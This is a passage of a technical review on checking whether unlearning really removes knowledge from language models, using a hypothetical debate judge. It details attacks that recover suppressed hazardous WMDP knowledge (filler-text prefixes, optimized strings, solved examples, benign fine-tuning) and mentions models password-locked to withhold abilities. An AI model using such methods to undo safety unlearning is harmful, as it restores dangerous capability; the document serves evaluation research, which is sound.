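In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) distinguished between failing to answer a question and not knowing the answer. They took the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, whatever the model wrote. Zephyr with RMU, apparently the same released model that Doshi and Stickland had tested, scored 14% on its written answers but 30% on its letter probabilities. The 30% score equals the best result from a changed prompt in the table, although the prompt was unchanged. Jang and colleagues concluded that the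 format of the answers better explained many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

When a judge scores below chance, the first thing to check is how many answers are missing. The accuracy on answered questions is also useful to report, but a model may answer mainly the questions it knows best, so this figure can't be treated as its accuracy on the whole test.

### Tests on newer unlearning methods

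Jang and colleagues tried similar prompts on eight unlearning methods. The prompts had little effect on any except ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to avoid the words it would predict from an expert on the subject. Zephyr with ELM scored 30% on the plain questions and 57% when a passage of Hindi preceded each one, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. The same passage raised the scores of ELM versions of Mistral and two Llama models to between 47% and 59%.

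The Hindi passage was placeholder text about page layout and contained no biology, so the recovered answers must have come from the model. Filler in English or Latin raised Zephyr's score only to about 40%, and translating the question into Hindi didn't help at all. This pattern would have been hard to predict, and experimenters who tried only translations would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

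*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared ordinary solved examples with a much stronger attack. The attack used an automated search, guided by the original model's activations, to find a string of text that would undo the unlearning when placed before the questions. The results below are for Llama-3-8B on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 69%. NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad are other training methods for unlearning.

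| Method | Plain question | Best result with solved examples | With the optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 54.2% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 62.5% |

The optimized string brought back most of the knowledge OrthoGrad had hidden and almost none of what RMU had hidden, although the two methods look equally thorough in the first two columns of scores. A single string cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the models whose scores recovered must have kept a great deal of suppressed knowledge. A debater is unlikely to write such a string, and finding one requires access to the weights, but it is still useful as a worst case for what a prompt can revive.

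The middle column has a further problem, because the solved examples had probably reduced the models, in many cases, to repeating one letter. Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on two models with examples from three sources, and in 12 of the 30 results the model got either 314 or 315 of the 1,273 questions right. Scores from guessing would vary much more, whereas a model that always gives the same letter would score the same whatever the method. SimNPO's drop on Zephyr, from 46% on the plain questions to 27% with examples, also suggests repetition, because a prompt can't remove knowledge from the weights. A low score after solved examples is evidence of ignorance only if the judge still does well, with the same kind of prompt, on subjects it was supposed to keep. Rotating the options would also expose a judge stuck on one letter.

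ELM on Zephyr was again the exception. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 40% with examples from the hazardous test itself, and to 56% with examples from ordinary school and college biology. The less closely related examples helped more, which is convenient for experimenters because examples from a neighboring subject are less likely to give away answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that prompts can add new information to an unlearned model and proposes that evaluations keep such additions to a minimum. For Tarnsund, suitable examples would be solved questions about bridges in other towns rather than about who supplied Tarnsund's new cables.

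### Examples, or just a fuller context

An elicitation prompt's failure is easier to interpret if the same prompt has worked on a model that certainly had the knowledge. Censored models can serve as these positive controls. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that often deny or distort facts about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have the facts.

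Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate questions on these subjects and kept 90 that a Qwen3 model tended to answer inaccurately. They then looked for prompts that would get more of the truth from two Qwen3 models. One successful method put 16 earlier questions on uncensored subjects into the context, with the model's own truthful answers. Another method replaced the usual chat format with a document to continue, in which a censored system had just evaded the question and an unbiased one was about to reply. A simpler version turns the question into an unfinished statement and uses it to start the model's answer. For the bridge, this would be "The Tarnsund harbour bridge closed in March 2025 because".

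The solved examples and the document format also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed every falsehood, even though the knowledge was there, so some suppressed facts would probably stay hidden in a judge given the same prompts. Plain encouragement may help even less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a short cue in the prompt improved one model's recall by only 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

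Casademunt and colleagues attribute most of the gain from the 16 examples to the filled context rather than to the model imitating honest answers, because random, unrelated chat also made the answers notably more honest. Filling the context may weaken the effect of the censorship training. The content of the examples may still matter for some models, since DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned the earlier factual questions in its reasoning before it answered. Honesty began to fall when the number of examples reached 32.

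If five solved questions raise a judge's accuracy, experimenters need to know whether five pages of chat would have raised it as much. The judge had the knowledge in either case, but experimenters need the comparison to learn what brought it out. This matters because a debate also fills the context with several pages of text, which might have the same effect.

### A debate transcript as a prompt

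None of these experiments used a debate, so the claim that a debate transcript can revive suppressed knowledge is only an inference from their results. But a transcript is long, takes the form of a conversation and is full of facts about the subject, and each of these features has helped some model recall something.

The evidence on related facts comes from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which studied why models answer simple factual questions better after writing out their reasoning, even though such questions don't require multiple steps. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning and deleted every statement that linked an answer to the question. They gave the model the remaining list and had it answer without reasoning. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one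 of several attempts was correct. The facts in a transcript may help a judge in the same way.

A conversation on the subject can also revive unlearned answers. When Diamant and colleagues preceded each question with a scripted conversation that gradually led up to the subject, the accuracy of Zephyr with ELM rose from 27% to 54%. But on Llama-3-8B, accuracy stayed at about 25% for all five unlearning methods. This risk therefore depends on how researchers made the judge, and it should not arise for a model that never stored the facts.

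A transcript may also mislead the judge. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning contained invented facts, its final answer was more likely to be false. In a debate, one side argues for something untrue, so the judge reads misleading cues along with helpful ones. Nobody can predict which cues will have more influence, so it makes sense to measure the transcript's effect on the judge in question.

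The natural control is a text on the same topic that does not establish the answer. For the bridge, experimenters could prepare and use this text as follows.

1. They take a debate transcript and delete every statement that favors one cause over another. The bridge's age, its traffic and the way engineers inspect cables and foundations can stay.
2. They add more neutral material until the text is as long as the transcript.
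3. They write a second text of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as the history of the tea trade.
4. They ask the judge the question with no text, after the unrelated text and after the neutral one.
5. They repeat all of this with a comparable second model that never met the facts.

Length matters because even meaningless text can raise a model's accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Without the unrelated text, experimenters might attribute an effect of length to the topic.

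The second model is a check on whether the neutral text contains clues to the answer. Suppose that over many such questions the judge scores 27% with no text, 29% after the unrelated text and 41% after the neutral text, while the second model stays near 26% throughout. The neutral text has then probably helped the judge recall something. If the second model also rises to 41%, the text contains clues and needs rewriting. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that reason before answering. Inference from related facts can help whether or not the model has stored the answer, but help with recall should make a difference only if it has.

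Clues to the answer are hard to keep out of a prompt. Diamant and colleagues had to abandon one method, in which a model wrote the text before each question, because the text repeatedly contained hints. For instance, the text before a question about how whooping-cough bacteria evade vaccines mentioned changes in the bacteria's surface proteins. The equivalent for Tarnsund would be a remark that the town had been slow to repaint its cables.

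Removing the clues can make the test miss knowledge the judge has, because the details that point to the answer may also trigger the memory. A judge might recall the closure only on reading about broken wires, which the neutral text cannot mention. Even if accuracy stays flat after the neutral text, the full transcript may still trigger the memory. Experimenters can partly check for this by having the second model judge the same debates. That model has nothing to recall, so any gain must come from the transcripts. If the two models follow arguments equally well on other subjects and the judge gains much more from these debates, memory is the likely reason.

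## Fine-tuning on related facts

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the judge's weights, and it can restore answers that no prompt has brought out. The simplest test trains the judge on the forgotten facts themselves and measures how fast it relearns them, since a model should relearn facts faster if it never fully lost them. But experimenters rarely know how fast a model without the knowledge would learn the same facts, and some unlearning methods slow down fine-tuning on purpose. Also, once the judge has read the cause of the Tarnsund closure in a training document, a correct answer no longer shows that it already knew the cause.

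Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training a model on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove and testing it on others.

### Train on some facts, test on the others

Suppose the experimenters want the judge to forget 785 local news stories, each from a different town, including one about the Tarnsund closure. The held-out-facts test then works as follows.

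1. The experimenters check that the original model knows the facts and that the facts are independent, so that learning 784 of them gives no practical help in guessing the last.
2. They split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V.
3. They unlearn all the facts, T and V together.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned judge on T, with the right answers.
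5. They ask it the questions in V.

If Tarnsund is in the held-out set V, the judge will have trained on facts about a cancelled ferry in one town and a school fire in another, but on nothing about the bridge. If it then answers most of V correctly, the answers must have been in its weights before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on T can restore the facts in V because unlearning often leaves a model with a general tendency to avoid or garble a certain kind of answer. Fine-tuning on T counteracts that tendency, so the facts in V, which were suppressed by the same unlearning procedure, tend to come back too. If the weights no longer hold those facts, the score on V stays near chance.

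"Related" facts here are facts that the experimenters removed in the same way. Preferably, they are not about the same bridge, because those could give the answer away.

### What complete removal would mean

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the fact been different. For example, the fact could be whether a bridge closed on the 11th or the 12th of March, which nobody could guess. Developers could train a model and apply unlearning to it in a world where the bridge closed on the 11th, and do the same with another model in a world where it closed on the 12th. If nobody given one of the two models can use its weights to tell which world it came from with better than chance accuracy, the unlearning has removed the date.

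In symbols, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally likely dates, the uncertainty is one bit. The weights of a model that has learned the date remove almost all of it, and the weights of a model that has completely lost the date remove none.

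Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, but accuracy on V gives a lower limit. For questions with k equally likely options that a model answers with accuracy *a*, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

I ≥ log₂ k − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(k − 1), with h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

If the judge scores 60% on the four-option questions in V after training on T, its weights hold at least 2 − 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.40 bits per question, out of a possible 2. A high score therefore proves that the judge has residual knowledge, provided the facts are independent. If it scores 25%, the lower limit is zero. A score that low is evidence against residual knowledge but doesn't rule it out, because this particular training may have failed to recover what remains.

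The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. The cause of the closure could be guessed, so for questions like that one, experimenters still need a control model that was never exposed to the facts.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also expresses residual knowledge in bits, but its bits measure how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belonged to the material it was meant to forget. One Llama model still had 0.41 bits after gradient-based unlearning, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the material. The near-zero result for the retrained model is some evidence that the measure works. However, a model's activations can show that a text is familiar even when the model can't answer questions about it.

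### The results of 2024

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four sets of facts. The first, *Years*, pairs twentieth-century events with their dates. The second comes from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, which they sorted into ten categories with little shared content. The third is a stripped-down version of the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The fourth, *Random Birthdays*, assigns random birth years to invented people. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning before it could forget them, whereas it had learned the other three sets in pretraining, the first phase of training on general text.

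They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which trains the model to be less likely to produce the texts to be forgotten and more likely to produce others) and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. For the main results, they required that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fall by no more than 5%.

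RMU and gradient difference substantially lowered accuracy on the facts to be unlearned, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After fine-tuning on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for everything learned in pretraining. It reached at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still recovered the dates in *Years* when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%.

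*Random Birthdays* was the exception. RMU again failed to remove the facts, but after the other two methods recovery was under 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They had only one such set, so this explanation is tentative, but anyone who tests an unlearning method by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them may overestimate how thoroughly the method would remove the judge's older knowledge.

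As a positive control, they also taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the facts were certainly still in the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after the unlearning, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. This was a fairly hard case, because the model had to suppress some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The test could still miss facts if an unlearning method suppressed each one in a different part of the network, because undoing one suppression would not restore the others.

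### Correcting the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

Giving the original model the same training is sensible, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. But the recovery rate does not correct for chance. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model with none of the knowledge scores 25% by guessing and has a recovery rate of 0.25/0.60 = 0.42, which could easily be misread as 42% of the knowledge surviving.

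Subtracting the chance level *c* from both accuracies fixes this:

corrected recovery = (accuracy of the unlearned model − c) / (accuracy of the original model − c).

This is the same as applying the guessing formula to both models and dividing one known share by the other. The next table assumes the original model scores 60%.

| Accuracy on V after retraining | Recovery rate | Corrected recovery |
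|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 0% |
| 31% | 52% | 17% |
| 40% | 67% | 43% |
| 52.8% | 88% | 79% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% |

The main finding from 2024 still holds after the correction. A recovery rate of 88% becomes 79% if the original model scored 60%, and 83% if it scored 90%. The correction matters much more when the recovery rate is low. If the original model scored 98% on the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of 34% and a corrected recovery of only 13%. In that case, the two successful methods had removed nearly all the knowledge this test could detect.

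Even 25% may be too low a floor, because keeping the best of several runs inflates a score here as it does with prompts. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, trained for six passes through T and kept the best score on V. The best of 36 independent models guessing on 157 questions would score about 32%. Successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still worth measuring. The obvious way is to run the same search on a control model and take its best score. If that score replaces *c*, a model that just got lucky has a corrected recovery near zero.

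Some later work reports a difference instead of a ratio. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. This measures how much knowledge unlearning suppressed without removing, but it's a poor measure of what a judge knows. If unlearning has no effect and the model scores 60% before and after retraining, the difference is zero, the same as for complete removal. Accuracy after retraining is a better first check when choosing a judge.

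### Revealing and teaching

The test assumes that T contains nothing that helps answer V. To come close to this, Deeb and Roger had to discard all but 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, which included near-duplicates and groups of exercises built on the same template. Most of the discarded questions were probably harmless, but a filter that discards too few lets the judge learn the answers during the test.

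A small mistake in the dataset can change the result. In an early version of *Random Birthdays*, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the birthdays after every method. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Fine-tuning data can also leak information in subtler ways than repeating a name. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU existed, so it cannot have known anything about them. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors still significantly raised its accuracy on questions about the others. The questions must have shared some pattern, such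 as a typical kind of right answer. Experimenters who saw the same rise in a model that had undergone unlearning would have attributed it to hidden knowledge.

A control model that was never taught the facts exposes this kind of leak. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2% (49 of 157 correct), about what chance and a search over settings could produce, so the control learned little or nothing about V from T.

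For example, a debate judge and the control might both score about 25% on V before any retraining. If training on T raises the judge to 48% and the control only to 27%, the training has revealed knowledge the judge already had. If both reach 48%, the training has taught both models new knowledge. If the control reaches 33%, some of the judge's gain is due to teaching, and replacing chance with 33% in the guessing formula gives a known share of (0.48 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 22%. The control should be similar to the judge in size and general ability, since a weaker model might fail to learn a pattern that the judge uses. A model trained on filtered data can be the control if the filter worked.

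Another way to rule out teaching the model the facts is to train it on unrelated text. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and asked the WMDP questions again. The results for biology were as follows.

| Model and method | Original model | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
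| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Part of the rise comes from the models leaving fewer questions unanswered, but guessing would have brought them only to 25%, and they scored 66% or more. They trained for 1,000 steps, though 100 were usually enough on a companion set of biology questions. A few of the web pages may have touched on biology, but the models can hardly have learned the answers to more than a thousand specialized questions from them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with even less material. Training on five examples from outside the forgotten set raised an RMU model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning.

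Training an unlearned judge to assess debates could therefore revive the forgotten answers even if none of the transcripts concerned the forgotten subject.

Retraining can also repair damage that has little to do with the subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on a Zephyr model that could answer little of anything after gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the forgotten texts. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten questions by 17 points, but it also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Three similarly damaged versions of a Llama model recovered at most about one point, which would look like excellent unlearning if nobody had checked their general accuracy. Experimenters should therefore run a general test before and after retraining.

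### Which training text revives the most

The same subject may not be the best source for T, since unrelated text can revive forgotten answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than topic. They had a model unlearn ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning on one of two sets. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same phrasing to ask for the full names of different authors.

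The second set revived far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on other details about the same authors recovered no names, while training on other authors' names recovered the forgotten ones within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the name questions scored 0.45 for similarity to the forgotten questions, and the questions about birthplaces and other details scored 0.23.

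They say this happens because unlearning suppressed the opening words of answers more strongly than the names. In an answer such as "The full name of the author is …", the opening words recur in every example and the name occurs in only one. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored the opening words, and the model then gave the right name.

For Tarnsund, this suggests that questions of the form "Why did the bridge in … close?" about other towns are a stronger test than questions about Tarnsund's population or mayor. They are also less likely to leak the answer. Experimenters who train only on loosely phrased articles may miss knowledge that another format would have brought out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* likewise found that relearning usually takes fewer examples when they are in the same format as the unlearning data.

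Topic may still matter in other settings. Yoon and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had found a clear advantage for text close to the forgotten topic, and they attribute much of that advantage to longer training on the closer texts. When they trained for equally long on each text and compared the best results from any step, meaningless filler revived facts about Harry Potter roughly as well as descriptions of the characters did. Recovery also rose and fell during training, which is a reason to test the judge at many points and not only at the end.

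Varying how the questions were phrased during unlearning made the names much harder to recover. When Yoon and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions before unlearning, no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning. However, the unlearned model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove.

### Models trained to withhold answers

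Experimenters can make another positive control for this test by password-locking a model, which means training it to perform as if it lacked some knowledge or skill unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to see what the model can really do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) and *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) study how well elicitation works on models trained to withhold abilities in this general way.

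To apply the idea to a judge, experimenters could train a copy of the original model, from before any unlearning, to answer the 785 news questions at random unless the prompt begins with the password. The copy might then score 90% with the password and 25% without it. Next, they would fine-tune the copy on T and test it on V, both without the password. If it scores 85%, the fine-tuning is good at undoing this kind of suppression, and a score of 26% from the unlearned judge after the same fine-tuning is some evidence that the judge lacks the knowledge. If the copy scores only 30%, the judge's 26% is very weak evidence, because the same method failed to recover knowledge that the copy had.

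Knowledge hidden by a password lock is probably easy to recover, because the developers only taught the model when to hold an answer back. An unlearning method may damage the pathways that produce the answer, so it makes sense to add a second, harder control, such as the model with frozen layers that Deeb and Roger built. If the procedure recovers the facts from both controls but not from the judge, either the judge's knowledge is gone or the unlearning hid it in a way that neither control imitates.

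### Distillation after unlearning

The failures of 2024 came from changing a model that already had the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether starting from fresh weights would work better. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

Their first experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically when one of them still has knowledge in its weights that the other lacks. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second one, which they called the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random starting weights, to give the same outputs as the oracle on both languages, until each was almost indistinguishable from it. An experimenter could hardly have told the two students apart by asking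 them questions. But when all three models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the random student and the oracle, which learned at about the same speed.

A real experimenter has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead distilled an ordinary unlearned model into a randomly initialized student. The student was much harder to retrain than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the material.

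The student is trained on the teacher's outputs and doesn't inherit its weights, so knowledge that the teacher never expresses has no direct way to reach the student. Some knowledge may still leak through the teacher's outputs or the text used for distillation. For example, if an article in that text names the corroded cables, the teacher's predictions for the rest of the article will reflect that fact, and the student may partly learn it.

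Distillation from scratch costs far more than ordinary unlearning. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They mixed its weights with random noise N,

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

and then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged copy. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the forgotten material harder to relearn but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

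Those figures come from small models that had learned Korean or multiplication. In a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, relearning also became slower, but the model lost an average of 4.88% on MMLU. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Such a loss could make a judge worse at following arguments.

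Their relearning test trains on the forgotten material itself, so it needs the oracle as a baseline for learning speed. If the judge is meant to forget separate facts, experimenters can avoid this problem by running the held-out-facts test on the student.

### Methods from 2026

Newer methods try to get similar resistance without training a new model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary while it reads the forgotten texts. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the activations along these, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their theoretical model gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* as roughly

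1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T here is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If cσₖ²T = 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which acts on the minor directions. They combined it with existing techniques, including MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts, and CIR, which removes dominant directions from each training update. They then ran the held-out-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

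| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 89% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 78% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

The last column subtracts 25% and uses the original model's 57.6%, measured without retraining, as the denominator. The best combination kept general ability almost intact and left little for retraining to recover. With fewer than 157 questions in the test part, 31.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The earlier conclusion that fine-tuning restores nearly everything therefore no longer holds for every method. But adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference, so minor directions don't fully explain the result.

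The formula implies that a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps, so a judge may pass a test that uses a short retraining run but fail one that uses a longer run. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training would not reliably restore the minor directions, because the updates along them tend to cancel out. Experimenters can check this for their own judge by extending the run until the score on V stops rising.

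Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, train for statistical independence directly. For every word to be forgotten, they take the activations from which the model predicts it and reduce a measure of dependence between the two, called HSIC, which is zero exactly when the activations carry no information about the word. They prove that

EM − EM⊥ ≤ C √HSIC,

where EM is the share of forgotten words that the model predicts correctly, EM⊥ is the share it would get right by guessing common words and C depends on the model. On Llama-3-70B, the method lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and cost only 0.2 points on MMLU.

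Unlearning can also be precise enough to remove some facts and keep closely related ones, which is what a debate judge needs. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of fictitious people, then had it forget only some of the occupations. Accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with the new method.

The condition resembles Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal, but it applies to the model's activations on particular texts rather than to its weights. The weights can contain a fact that those activations don't reveal, and later training may bring it back. Shkabrii and colleagues themselves warn that passing current benchmarks does not prove that information can't be recovered. A judge made this way should still be given the held-out-facts test.

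## Reading knowledge from internal activations

Unlike fine-tuning, probing leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Researchers use a probe to look for the answer in what the judge computes while it reads a question. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3 8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers. The most common kind of probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers fit the coefficients on questions whose answers they know, then check whether the score picks out the right answers to other questions.

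If it does, the activations contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract, even if the judge's own answers are no better than guesses.

### A model that always answered yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises with a proposed conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in 600 trials. In another 600, they had made a single edit, such as adding a negation, so that it no longer followed. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

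A linear probe on the same model's activations had an AUC of 0.964, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 0.5. The test used only logical structures that were not used to fit the probe.

Most of this information was available without a probe. A model assigns a number called a logit to every candidate for its next token and normally outputs the candidate with the highest one. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. This margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and ranking the trials by it gave an AUC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model always chose YES over NO. If, for example, the margin were usually about 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, a cut-off at 5 would separate them well, but the model's own cut-off at 0 would count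 them all as valid. When the researchers fitted a better cut-off on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they moved the average margin close to zero.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
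| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. In both larger models, the probe scored only about 0.01 higher than the margin. Experimenters whose judge performs at chance should therefore check its output probabilities first, as Jang and colleagues did with answer letters. A probe is evidence of hidden knowledge only to the extent that it outperforms those probabilities.

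### Computed from the prompt or recalled from memory

The always-YES model had the premises in its prompt, so it did not have to remember anything, and the probe detected the result of a computation on them. Villuri and colleagues tested how much the probe's score depended on the premises by replacing or removing them. The AUC was 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another problem and 0.817 with none. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, probably because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, plausibility was little help, and the AUC fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them.

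The same distinction applies to a debate judge. If the Tarnsund judge has just read a transcript that quotes the inspection report, its activations will contain information about corrosion whether or not it learned about the closure in training. To test for knowledge from training, experimenters have to probe the judge when it has seen only the question and options. Even then, a probe result that favours corrosion may reflect inference, so they should also run the probe on a comparable model that was not trained on the facts.

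For ordinary questions about stored facts, probes often find little knowledge that the model's answers don't already show. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes on models' activations to predict the right option and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' own. They use the term "knowledge–prediction gap" for the difference between what a model's activations encode and what it answers. The table shows the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.

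| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| MMLU humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.3 | 0.0 |

In a model that has not undergone unlearning, baseline accuracy captures nearly all the scientific knowledge that this kind of probe can find. This may not hold for an unlearned judge, because unlearning can leave facts stored in the model that its answers no longer reveal.

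The tests may also account for part of the large gaps. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the right answers can learn to favor that option, which improves its accuracy without showing that the model knew more about any particular question.

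### Recognizing the right option

Dingeto developed the Probe of Internal Recognition for cases in which a model may be withholding an answer. It is based on the Concealed Information Test, a forensic technique in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The probe uses the options of a multiple-choice question instead of crime details, and the model's activations instead of the suspect's response.

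1. Collect a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each option, at one chosen layer.
3. For each question, subtract the average of the wrong options from the right option.
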